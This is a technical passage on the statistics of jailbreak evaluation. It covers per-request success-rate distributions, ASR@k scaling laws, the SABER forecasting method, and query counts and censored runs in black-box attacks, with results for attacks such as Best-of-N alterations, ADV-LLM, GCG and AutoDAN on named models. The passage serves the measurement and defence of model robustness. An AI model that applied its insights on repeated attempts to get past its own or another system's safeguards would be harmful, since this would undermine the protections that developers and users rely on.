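| α and β both below 1 | Peaks at 0 and 1 |
| α below 1, β at least 1 | Peak at 0, falling from there |
| α at least 1, β below 1 | Rising to a peak at 1 |
| α and β both above 1 | One peak between 0 and 1 |

A two-peaked Beta distribution always has ρ above 1/3, because α+β is then less than 2. But a ρ above 1/3 does not prove two peaks. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.2, for example, ρ is 0.42 and the histogram has only one peak, at 0.

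Even together, μ and ρ do not determine ASR@k when k is large. A Beta distribution with α = 0.070 and β = 0.164 has the same mean and ρ as C. Its ASR@10 is 42%, close to C's 48%, but its ASR@100 is only 50%, compared with 97% for C. The Beta distribution gives many cases success rates far closer to 0 than C's 0.03, and a hundred trials are not enough to break them. μ and ρ are therefore a poor substitute for publishing the number of successes on each case.

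As both parameters shrink towards zero, the Beta distribution approaches a set like B. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) applies similar mathematics to repeated scientific experiments and calls ρ = 1 the degenerate case, in which every probability is 0 or 1. An ordinary Beta distribution never puts a case at exactly 0, so it implies every case breaks eventually. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest adding a separate share of unbreakable cases. If that share is 20%, ASR@k levels off at 80%.

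### Hard cases or stalled runs

A plot can have peaks at 0 and 1 because the cases differ in difficulty, as in B, or because each run of the attack either works or stalls, even though the cases are equally hard.

Suppose that on each of 100 cases, 30% of runs produce a prompt that always works and the rest produce one that never works. With one run per case and ten answers to each finished prompt, the plot shows about 30 cases at 1 and 70 at 0, like B. But a fresh run has the same 30% chance on every case, so the histogram of true success rates per case matches A, and ten fresh runs would break 97% of the cases. Restarting a stalled run helps here, but it would not help on the 70 cases in B that never break.

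No analysis of one run per case can separate the two explanations. Under both, a run on a randomly chosen case succeeds with probability μ, so they predict the same data. The tester needs at least two independent runs on each case and a record of which case each run belongs to. Two runs would both succeed on 30% of cases in B, but on only 9% if all cases are equally hard. Pooling all runs into one histogram without case labels discards this information.

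Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured both kinds of variation in small open models. Biroli made 100 random alterations to each harmful request and sampled 300 answers to each altered version. Most experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a black-box attacker cannot do, but a check that altered the request's characters instead showed the same structure.

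For a typical request to Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted parameters imply that half of the alterations work less than 0.5% of the time, while the best ones work about 60% of the time. For Gemma 2 9B, the median alteration works about 5% of the time and the best about 7%. Luck in the choice of alteration therefore matters a great deal on Llama but very little on Gemma. Sampling only one answer per alteration would hide this difference, because the success rate would then depend only on the average over alterations. The absolute rates are probably much too high, because a human audit on another of the models confirmed only 14% of the answers that the main judge had flagged.

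Long searches can vary even more between runs. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested AI agents with Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. In one configuration, five random seeds produced 23 findings, an average of 4.6, but one seed accounted for 16 of them. Five seeds are too few to show a second peak, but a tester who had used only one could have reported 16 findings or fewer than two.

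If a run produces a score instead of a yes or no, a *hurdle model* can separate stalling from quality by first estimating how often a run makes any progress, then describing the scores of the runs that do. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this method for repeated agent runs. It also warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks makes the intraclass correlation higher than it is within any single task. There is a similar risk in attack benchmarks, where mixing an easy category of requests with a hard one raises ρ even if the cases within each category are alike.

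### Peaks that the measurement creates

With one trial per case, every histogram has two peaks, because the observed rate can only be 0 or 1. More trials reveal the real shape gradually. These are the expected numbers of cases after five trials:

| Successes in five trials | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
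| 5 | 0 | 30 | 21 |

The cases in A now appear to range from very hard to fairly easy, although they are identical. Calculating ρ directly from these observed rates gives 0.20 instead of 0. In general, n trials per case give an apparent value r of about ρ + (1−ρ)/n, so the corrected estimate is (n×r − 1)/(n − 1). This corrects ρ but not the histogram. C shows 60 cases with no successes, and nothing in the table distinguishes them from cases that can never break. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that n trials lack the resolution to measure a success rate between 0 and 1/n.

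Repeated trials that are not independent can create false peaks, no matter how many are run. With a fixed seed, each case in A succeeds in either all 100 trials or none, so A looks exactly like B. Temperature 0 has nearly the same effect. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) re-ran models at this setting and found that 12% to 58% of the responses were identical character for character, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, answers at temperature 0 varied so little that the analysis treats the data as 225 independent items rather than 6,750 separate runs.

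Temperature 0 may also change the mean. On a case with p = 0.30, the model's most likely answer could well be a refusal, so all 100 cases in A might have a measured success rate of 0. A judge at temperature 0 can add to the false peaks, as in the experiments of Monteuuis and colleagues.

Sometimes the test case determines whether an attack succeeds. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, on Jev, a system that chooses among declared actions. The study made five calls on each of 510 cases, then repeated the whole procedure twice. In 506 cases, Jev chose the attacker's action equally often in all three runs. The results for each case were therefore very stable, but the histogram does not necessarily have two peaks, because the agreement would be just as high if the attack failed on nearly every case.

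### Testing for two peaks

Running new trials on the cases with no successes is a check that takes little compute. Among cases with five failures in five trials, the success rate in the new trials would be 30% in A, about 3% in C and 0% in B. Cases that succeeded every time need the same check. The check must use only the new trials, because some cases will have reached an end of the histogram by luck in the original ones.

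A fuller test fits a model to the counts. If p follows a Beta distribution, the number of successes s in n trials follows a *beta-binomial* distribution:

P(s) = (n choose s) × B(s+α, n−s+β) / B(α, β)

Here "n choose s" is the number of ways to place s successes among n trials, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Feng and colleagues fit this formula directly to the counts, because fitting a Beta curve to the observed rates treats the noise in those rates as real differences between cases. The fit supports peaks at both ends if the confidence intervals for α and β both lie entirely below 1.

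A Beta distribution cannot describe every two-peaked histogram. In C the peaks are at 0.03 and 0.93, slightly inside the range, and a Beta distribution can only have two peaks if they are at exactly 0 and 1. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, suggest a mixture with one Beta component for each peak. Adding a component never worsens the fit, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a second component. To test for one, the tester can simulate data from the fitted one-component model, with the same numbers of cases and trials, and fit both models to each simulated set. If the fit improves more in the real data than in almost all of the simulations, that is evidence for a second component, though the fitted curve must still show two separate peaks. General-purpose tests such as Hartigan's dip test are less suitable with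 few trials because they assume continuous data, and five trials allow only six different rates.

### Measured histograms

Feng and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with three attacks, two targets and two automated judges. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text that it appends to a request, Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests, and the third attack randomly alters letters, as in Best-of-N. These are the fitted parameters under one of the judges, with the mean and ρ that follow from them:

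| Attack | Target | α | β | Mean | ρ | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.63 | Peaks at 0 and 1 |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | 0.32 | Rising to 1 |
| Altered letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 0.28 | Peak at 0 |
| Altered letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 0.06 | Peak at 0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 0.17 | Peak at 0 |
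| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 5.55 | 10% | 0.14 | Peak at 0 |

The other judge gave the same shape for every pair. Two of the 12 combinations therefore have peaks at both ends, eight are concentrated near 0, and two rise towards 1. Whether the histogram had two peaks depended on the pairing of attack and target, since ADV-LLM produced two peaks on one target and only one on the other.

The practical effect resembles the difference between A and B. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than randomly altering letters with one attempt per request, but a lower one with 15. Many of the requests that ADV-LLM failed to break at first were ones it would hardly ever break.

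The count of two in 12 is approximate because it assumes the Beta distribution fits reasonably well. Nine combinations passed the goodness-of-fit tests, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues link the poor fits to more cases near 0 or 1 than the model allows, so one or two of the other combinations may also have a second peak. With only 159 cases, passing the tests is also weak evidence of a good fit.

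Success rates on older models also mostly cluster near 0. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted success rates for 159 HarmBench requests, using Best-of-N data on models from 2024 and earlier, and made similar plots for mathematics problems. In most of these distributions, even the easiest item had a success rate of only about 0.01 or 0.1, which rules out a peak near 1. For Llama 3 8B, by contrast, attacks succeeded at least once on every request within the sampling budget, and the distribution lacked the long tail of very hard cases.

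Freenor and colleagues published a histogram of success rates for 384 attack prompts, each sent 50 times to an application simulated with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The histogram has a peak near 0 and some prompts at higher rates. Because it counts attack prompts rather than harmful goals, it cannot show whether some goals are harder to achieve than others.

Larsen sent plain requests without any attack, and found a large group that the models consistently refused and a smaller group with variable outcomes. For Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the 876 requests got the same label on all 20 answers, and 14% had less than 80% agreement. The variable group consisted mostly of requests about copyrighted material. Of 112 such requests, 89% fell below 80% agreement, and the model complied in 46% of the answers, perhaps because it does not reliably classify reproducing such text as harmful. The HarmBench subset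 that Feng and colleagues used leaves out copyright requests, so the choice of benchmark alone can determine whether many or few requests fall in the middle of a histogram.

Under the stricter judging rules in Biroli's study, attacks never succeeded on up to 43 of 400 requests. Biroli treats such requests as *censored*, meaning that the data give only an upper limit for p, and fits them together with the rest. Dropping requests with too few successes to measure individually would have raised the typical success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from about 6% to 13%, because those requests form the left-hand end of the histogram.

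## From the histogram to the chance of success within k trials

A tester who knew p exactly for every test case could calculate ASR@k from the formula for k trials. But at large k, ASR@k depends mostly on cases where few or no trials have succeeded yet, and the tester knows least about p for those cases. Several research groups have therefore looked for a law that predicts the outcome of thousands of trials from about a hundred. They agree that the left-hand end of the case histogram determines this outcome, but they disagree about the shape of that end.

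### A power law made of exponentials

On a single case, the chance that k trials all fail is (1−p)^k. This falls exponentially, since every extra trial multiplies it by 1−p. With p = 0.05, the chance of no success is 60% after ten trials, 0.6% after 100 and 0.004% after 200.

The average over many cases falls much more slowly. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" (2024) found that −log(ASR@k) was close to a × k^(−b), where the constants a and b depended on the model and the type of input. When ASR@k is near 1, −log(ASR@k) is approximately 1 − ASR@k, the share of cases not yet broken. In that range, the unbroken share therefore approximately follows the same power law, and each doubling of k multiplies it by 2^(−b). With b = 0.4, for example, doubling the number of trials breaks 24% of the remaining cases, and halving the remainder takes 5.7 times as many trials.

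Schaeffer and colleagues asked how both results could be true. They reanalysed the Best-of-N data on 159 HarmBench prompts for versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. On each prompt, the failure probability fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average across prompts followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B.

### How hard cases slow the average

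The explanation is that the cases break at very different speeds. Let f(p) be the height of the case histogram at p, scaled so that the total area is 1. The unbroken share is the average of (1−p)^k over the cases:

1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1−p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, any case with a sizeable p has almost certainly broken, so only the part of the histogram near p = 0 contributes. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b. For small p, (1−p)^k is also close to e^(−kp), which gives:

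1 − ASR@k ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp

Extending the integral from 0 to infinity changes almost nothing, because e^(−kp) is tiny for larger p. Substituting u = kp then takes k out of the integral:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The last integral defines the gamma function Γ(b), which extends factorials to non-integers. The result is a power law with exponent b, even though every case in the average follows an exponential.

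Under the same assumption, the share of cases with p below 1/k is (C/b) × k^(−b). The unbroken share is this number multiplied by Γ(b+1), which lies between 0.88 and 1 when b is between 0 and 1. So after 1,000 trials, the share of cases still unbroken is roughly the share with p below one in 1,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the unbroken share follows a power law with exponent b, the histogram must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. The rest of the histogram has no effect on the exponent. For instance, a flat histogram that starts at 0 gives b = 1 whether it extends to 0.1 or to 1.

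Llama 3 8B departed from the power law because it had no such accumulation of very hard cases. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget. An average of exponentials eventually falls at the rate of its slowest member, and on Llama 3 8B even that rate was fairly fast, so ASR@k rose more quickly than any power law allows.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the required shape might be common. Benchmark designers deliberately choose items with a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to results that form a striking pattern. If they are right, b depends on the choice of test cases as much as on the model. The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* raises a similar concern, that a related scaling law may reflect how harmful the prompts in a dataset are more than how a model's outputs vary in one situation.

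### Predicting 1,000 trials from 100

Feng and colleagues turned this mathematics into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, whose height near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), so the exponent b is simply α. The method has three steps:

1. Run n independent trials on every case and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable under the beta-binomial formula (a maximum-likelihood fit).
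3. Use α to extend the measured ASR@n to a larger number of trials.

The second step does not treat a case with no successes as unbreakable.

For the third step, the Beta distribution gives an exact expression:

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k)]

For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(−α), and the first does not depend on k. Dividing the expression for k trials by the one for n trials therefore cancels the first bracket and leaves:

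ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

This "anchored" version starts from the measured ASR@n and needs only α from the fit. It can partly correct for a Beta distribution that does not quite match the data, and it was the most accurate of three versions in most tests. Feng and colleagues provide the method as a Python package.

Take a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Its mean is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The exact expression gives the middle column below, and the last column shows what a reader would get by putting the mean alone into the formula for k trials:

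| k | ASR@k for Beta(0.4, 4) | Prediction from the mean alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

After 100 trials, about a quarter of the cases remain unbroken, although the mean alone suggests that an attacker will have broken them all. Starting from the 74% at 100 trials, the anchored formula predicts 89.5% at 1,000, close to the exact value of 89.4%. Reaching 95% would take about 6,600 trials.

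To test SABER on real data, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts per request for each of their 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. They drew 100 attempts per request at random, predicted ASR@1000 from those, and compared the prediction with the value from the full data. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its table of individual results supports the 1.66 in the abstract. A separate comparison with the same numbers of trials gives 1.8.

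The baseline had a mean error of 12.04 points in the main table, but it was easy to beat. It puts each case's observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)^k. With 100 trials, the lowest observed rate above zero is 1%, and a case with p = 1% is practically certain to break within 1,000 trials. The baseline therefore treats every case with a success as broken and all others as unbreakable, so its forecast for 1,000 trials almost equals the measured ASR@100. Because SABER's 86% reduction in error mainly shows that it is a mistake to assume nothing more will break, its small absolute errors are better evidence for the method.

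SABER also worked with less data. With ten attempts per request, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% for Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini, and the true value was 93.3%. With 100 attempts on only 40 requests instead of 159, the mean error at 1,000 trials rose to 2.9 points.

Nine of the 12 predictions of ASR@1000 were too low, and the largest error was six points, for randomly altered letters against GPT-4.1-mini. A small error in ASR can mean a large relative error in the unbroken share. For Jailbreak-R1 against the same target, SABER predicted 99.71% under one judge, and the true value was 99.97%. The predicted unbroken share was therefore 0.29% instead of 0.03%, about ten times too high.

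The method can also estimate how many trials an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, SABER predicted that altering letters would break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 trials, and the true number was 484. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows more slowly with the number of attempts when α is small. Ten times as many trials break 60% of the remaining cases when α = 0.4, but only 21% when α = 0.1. In their discussion of this use, however, they write that a small α means risk grows rapidly.

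### When attacks swap places

Because the mean and α can differ independently, the attack that is best on the first trial may not be best after many. The reversal between ADV-LLM and random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, which the previous section mentioned, is one example. The parameters that Feng and colleagues fitted show how it happens. The first two columns of success rates below follow from those parameters, and the last contains measured rates:

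| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | α | ASR@1 | ASR@15 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 27% | 52% | 75% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 20% | 79% | 99.97% |
| Altered letters | 0.37 | 15% | 56% | 93% |

ADV-LLM has the highest success rate on the first trial and the lowest after 15, because its histogram has a peak at each end. Jailbreak-R1 has few requests with a very high p, but also few with a p close to zero. According to the fitted curves, it overtakes ADV-LLM by the third trial.

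If no case is unbreakable and the Beta distribution is accurate, the attack with the larger α has the higher ASR@k once k is large enough, even if its mean success rate is lower. A benchmark that ranks attacks by ASR@1 therefore gives the ranking for attackers who try once, which may differ from the ranking for those who try many times. Publishing the whole curve of ASR@k would let readers find the ranking at the k they care about.

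k counts every trial equally, although one attack may need far more computation per trial than another. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) instead compares attacks by the number of computing operations they use. An attack that leads after 100 trials may not lead when all attacks use the same amount of computation.

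### A crossover to exponential growth

SABER assumes that the same exponent holds for every large k. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that it sometimes fails. They sampled answers repeatedly from Llama and OLMo models on benchmarks including AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and used Mistral 7B as the judge. With plain requests, the unbroken share followed a power law. When they added text from GCG or AutoDAN, two attacks that search for effective prompts, it generally fell faster and followed this form:

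1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

While k is well below 1/μ, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the curve looks like a power law with exponent ν. Beyond 1/μ, the exponential factor dominates, and the attack soon succeeds on the remaining cases.

In the theorem behind this formula, μ depends on the lowest success rate in the population of cases. If some cases have a success rate p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and the formula reduces to the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues. If the attack is strong enough to raise every case to at least a minimum p_min, (1−p)^k falls at least as fast as (1−p_min)^k, and μ equals −log(1−p_min). With p_min = 1%, the crossover comes at around 100 trials.

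Halder and colleagues saw the crossover under attack on Llama 3.2 3B. On a stronger GPT model, the power law persisted under attack, which would fit their explanation if the attack left some requests almost perfectly safe. They also show how a minimum chance of an unsafe answer could arise in a simplified mathematical model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, the possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and an attack shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. A strong shift gives every prompt a non-negligible chance of an unsafe answer, while a weak one leaves some prompts with almost none.

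### Altered inputs and repeated answers

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the idea that the crossover is a property of the model. The argument starts from an experiment with two budgets: the attacker makes N altered versions of each request and samples M answers (completions) to each version. For one request, every answer fails with this probability:

[average over alterations of (1−p)^M]^N

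Here p is the success rate of a single altered version. Averaging over the requests and subtracting the result from 1 gives ASR@(N, M), which has one value for each pair of budgets. The ordinary ASR@k, which uses a fresh alteration for each answer, is the case M = 1.

The two budgets are not interchangeable, because sampling more answers to an alteration that never works does not raise the chance of success. But when p is small for every alteration and M is modest, that chance depends almost entirely on the product N × M.

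Biroli describes the whole surface with a model from physics, in which the system has to cross a barrier to get from a safe answer to an unsafe one. The success rate of an altered request is

p = e^(−(s + h/T))

where T is the sampling temperature, s is a baseline barrier that belongs to the request, and h is an extra barrier that varies at random from one alteration to the next. (If the formula gives more than 1, the model sets p to 1.) Within a request, h follows an exponential distribution, and requests differ in how high it typically is. Five numbers then describe a target under a given kind of alteration:

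- the mean and the spread of the baseline barrier across requests;
- the mean and the spread of the requests' susceptibility to alterations, on a logarithmic scale;
- the correlation between the baseline barrier and the susceptibility.

With these five numbers, the fitted model reproduced the measured surface for Qwen 2.5 3B, up to 100 alterations and 100 answers to each, with a mean error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two numbers to each of the 400 requests, 800 in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 points. The fitted model also predicted success at four other temperatures from data at temperature 1, with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affects both barriers.

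### Why the exponent may drift

In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's overall success rate p is approximately normally distributed across requests, so p itself is approximately log-normal. Near zero, a log-normal histogram falls faster than any power of p, so the share of requests still unbroken after k trials has no fixed exponent in k. When the logarithm of that share is plotted against log k, the curve keeps getting steeper, roughly in proportion to log k.

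Measurements on Qwen 2.5 7B support this. The steepness rose from 0.33 at 30 alterations to 0.89 at 3,000 with Granite Guardian as the judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 with the stricter HarmBench classifier. A Beta distribution produces some steepening at first, but the steepness levels off at α once k is several times larger than β. A rising exponent could also help explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low, because a fixed exponent underestimates how quickly attacks succeed on the hard cases at larger k.

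A wide spread of success rates can reverse the ranking of targets as well as attacks. Biroli's fitted values imply that a first attempt breaks roughly 20% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 6% on Gemma 2 9B. But after 100 alterations, about 14% of requests would remain unbroken on Llama and only 4% on Gemma, because success rates on Llama are more spread out, and more of them are very low. These figures can't be used to rank the models by safety, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations separately for each model.

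### A crossover from too few cases

Biroli's explanation of the crossover is that every real test set is finite. With P cases, the unbroken share is an average of P exponentials. Once k is large enough, the hardest case outlasts all the others, and the average becomes

1 − ASR@k ≈ (1−p_min)^k / P

where p_min is now just the success rate on the hardest case in the set. This is an exponential whatever the shape of the wider population. To test the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the fitted curve until its own hardest request took over, and this happened at larger N in larger subsets.

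The choice of judge affects where the bend appears. Under Granite Guardian, each of the 400 requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 alterations on Qwen 2.5 3B, so the exponential regime began at roughly 110 trials. Under the HarmBench classifier, five requests never succeeded, and in the fitted model the bend comes at about 20,000 trials. On the 20 hardest requests, human reviewers mostly agreed with the stricter HarmBench classifier. They examined 97 answers that Granite Guardian had flagged and the HarmBench classifier had not, and considered only two harmful.

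Judge errors alone can therefore produce a crossover. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers to every request, no case can have an apparent success rate below 1%, and the data will show the exponential that Halder and colleagues derive. They used a single automated judge, so false successes may account for part of their result. But results on plain requests followed a power law with the same judge, so judge errors could explain the whole crossover only if the added text made those errors more common.

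Biroli's data do not directly refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli states that the model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step, and names GCG and AutoDAN, the two attacks Halder and colleagues used. Halder and colleagues also sampled more answers under the same conditions, while Biroli's long runs drew a new alteration each time. Biroli concludes that the crossover is "consistent with" an effect of finite datasets, which does not rule out a real minimum success rate under stronger attacks.

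### From 100 alterations to 10,000

For the main test, an extrapolation, Biroli fitted the five numbers to 100 alterations with 300 answers each, then ran a separate attack on the same 400 requests with 10,000 alterations and one answer to each. The comparison covered two Qwen models and three sets of labels, one from each of the two judges and one that required both to agree.

| Method | Typical error in the predicted unbroken share |
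|---|---|
| Biroli's five-number model | Factor of 1.04 to 1.23 |
| Beta distribution (Feng and colleagues) | Factor of 1.25 to 1.94 |
| Fitted power law | Factor of 1.4 to 20 |

The ranges cover the different models and labels, and the five-number model was the most accurate in every combination. It was also more accurate than the Beta distribution on requests left out of the fit. With the stricter labels, its typical error there was a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta distribution.

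This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that the model can produce forecasts from a small number of answers. The fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the run it predicted, whereas SABER predicted 1,000 attempts from 100. The long runs also covered only two small open models, and every run added noise to the internal representation of the request. Biroli did not run the black-box version, which changes the request's characters, to 10,000 alterations.

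The Qwen 2.5 7B results are more informative than the 3B results because the Beta distribution and Biroli's model diverge within a few hundred alterations, while many requests still contribute to the unbroken share. On the 3B model, under Granite Guardian, the Beta distribution and Biroli's model are equally accurate up to about 300 alterations. They diverge only after the unbroken share has fallen below 0.1%, which is less than one request out of 400, so the comparison depends on a few very hard requests.

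### What data would decide

The competing explanations predict different things about the steepness of the unbroken share, plotted on logarithmic axes, and about the effect of adding more cases of the same kind:

| Histogram near p = 0 | Steepness as k grows | Effect of adding cases |
|---|---|---|
| Power of p, as in a Beta distribution | Levels off at α | Any final exponential bend moves to larger k |
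| Log-normal | Keeps rising slowly | Any final exponential bend moves to larger k |
| No case below some minimum p | Rises sharply when k passes 1/p_min | The bend stays near the same k |
| Some cases unbreakable | Falls back towards 0 | The curve still levels off at the same share |

Repeating the attacks of Halder and colleagues on test sets of increasing size, with enough trials to pass the bend in each, could show whether the bend comes from a real minimum success rate or from the limited size of the test set. A bend that stayed in place would support a real minimum. If the test set's size causes the bend, how far it should move depends on the histogram. With Beta(0.4, 4) and 159 cases, the hardest case would probably have p below one in a million, so the limited size of the test set could not explain a bend at a few hundred trials.

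Measuring ASR at large k takes many trials, but a tester can skip further trials on cases that have already broken. Suppose that the per-trial success rates of 159 cases follow Beta(0.4, 4) and that each case has had 100 trials. About 42 will still be unbroken. If the Beta distribution is right, about 25 of those will break within the next 900 trials. If they are unbreakable, none will. Continuing only on the 42 takes at most 37,800 trials, compared with 143,100 for all the cases, and gives the same information about ASR@1000.

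No analysis of the first 100 trials could reliably replace this experiment. Cases with p = 0.001 and p = 0 both usually show no successes in 100 trials, yet 63% of the cases with p = 0.001 will break within 1,000. A forecast therefore has to assume a shape for the histogram, and the easy cases provide little help in checking that assumption. It is especially worthwhile to have people read the first flagged answer on each newly broken case, because a single false success there removes a case from the small group that determines the result.

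The hardest cases matter most for ASR@k because it measures how many cases an attacker can eventually break. A developer concerned with the worst outcome across millions of different user requests needs the opposite end of the histogram, where the success probabilities are highest. Anthropic's *forecasting rare behaviors* estimates the probability of a harmful response for many prompts and finds that the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts according to a power law. It uses this power law to extrapolate from a few thousand queries to millions.

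## Query counts and query budgets in black-box evaluation

To compare how many queries attacks need, a tester can record T, the number of queries a run makes up to and including its first success. T varies between runs and between test cases. It is unknown for runs that exhaust their query budget before succeeding, and how the tester treats those runs can change which attack appears to need the fewest queries.

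### The distribution of T

The simplest attack repeats independent one-query attempts, each with success probability p. T equals t when the first t−1 attempts fail and the next one succeeds:

P(T = t) = (1−p)^(t−1) × p

T follows a geometric distribution, with mean 1/p and, for small p, a median of about 0.69/p. With p = 1%, the mean is 100 queries and the median is 69, but about one run in 20 takes more than 298. T therefore varies a lot even on a single test case.

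Differences between cases lengthen the tail. The three made-up test sets from the discussion of histograms all have a mean ASR of 30%. Every case in A has p = 0.30. In B, 30 cases always break and 70 never do, and in C, 30 cases have p = 0.93 and 70 have p = 0.03. These are the query counts if each trial is one query:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median queries to success | 2 | None | 12 |
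| Mean queries to success | 3.3 | Infinite | 23.7 |
| Queries needed to break 99% of cases | 13 | Never | 140 |

In C, the chance that the next query succeeds falls from 30% at the start to 3% after ten failures. It falls because a case with ten failed queries is almost certainly one of the 70 hard ones, not because any case has become harder.

The mean number of attempts may be infinite. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the average of 1/p is (α+β−1)/(α−1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Five of the six α values from Feng and colleagues listed in the histogram section are below 1. For those attacks, any reported average number of attempts is finite only because the test stopped, and a larger budget would raise it.

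Many attacks use earlier replies to choose the next query, so T need not be geometric for them. But the departure may be small if later prompts are no better than earlier ones, because the search then behaves much like repeated sampling. In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to the intermediate prompts of four attacks on small open models, and compared each prompt's success rate with that of the first prompt. Only GCG's later prompts were consistently better. One attack had little room to improve because it started from handwritten templates that already worked well.

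### SimBA and the shape of query histograms

Researchers first studied query counts in detail for attacks on image classifiers. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which changes an image slightly in a random direction and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. One version changes single pixels, and another changes broad, smooth patterns across the image. Guo and colleagues tested both on 1,000 photographs that the classifier initially labelled correctly, since one it already mislabelled would count as a success without any attack.

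Guo and colleagues published histograms of the query counts as well as averages. When any wrong label counted as a success, the median was 944 queries for the pixel version of the attack and 582 for the smooth version. The averages were higher, at 1,665 and 1,283, because a few images took very many queries. They therefore considered the median more representative.

The ratio of median to mean roughly indicates the shape of the distribution. It is 0.69 for a geometric distribution with small p, but 0.57 and 0.45 here, which indicates a longer tail than a single geometric distribution has. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the medians were 297 and 312 and the means 322 and 353, so the ratios are about 0.9. The runs there had fairly similar lengths, as one would expect from a search that makes steady progress on images of similar difficulty.

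The attack was harder when the classifier had to give one particular wrong label. The smooth version again had the lower median, 4,854 queries against 7,038, but it failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries (3.5% according to the paper's table), while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. The pixel version also had the lower average, 7,899 queries against 8,824. A tester who cares about every image would therefore choose the pixel version, even though the smooth version is faster on a typical image.

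### Runs that end without a success

A run that stops after 10,000 queries without a success shows only that T, the number of queries needed to succeed, is greater than 10,000. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Leaving censored runs out makes the average too low because it excludes the longest runs.

The effect can be large. In Set C, the average number of queries to success is 23.7 without a limit. If the attacker stops after ten queries per case, about half of the cases remain unbroken, but the average over the successes falls to 2.7. The attack then looks about nine times as efficient, only because the attacker gives up on hard cases.

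Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, reported averages both ways. Their attack, SWITCH, takes a promising direction from a substitute network that the attacker controls and considers the opposite direction if the first does not help. They compared it with a baseline that never reverses and with an extended version that spends extra queries on estimating a new direction when neither works. The main paper averages over successes only. The supplement also includes failures, each at the budget of 10,000 queries. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 classifier:

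| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without reversal | 39.8% | 152 | 6,077 |
| SWITCH | 90% | 490 | 1,442 |
| Extended SWITCH | 100% | 555 | 555 |

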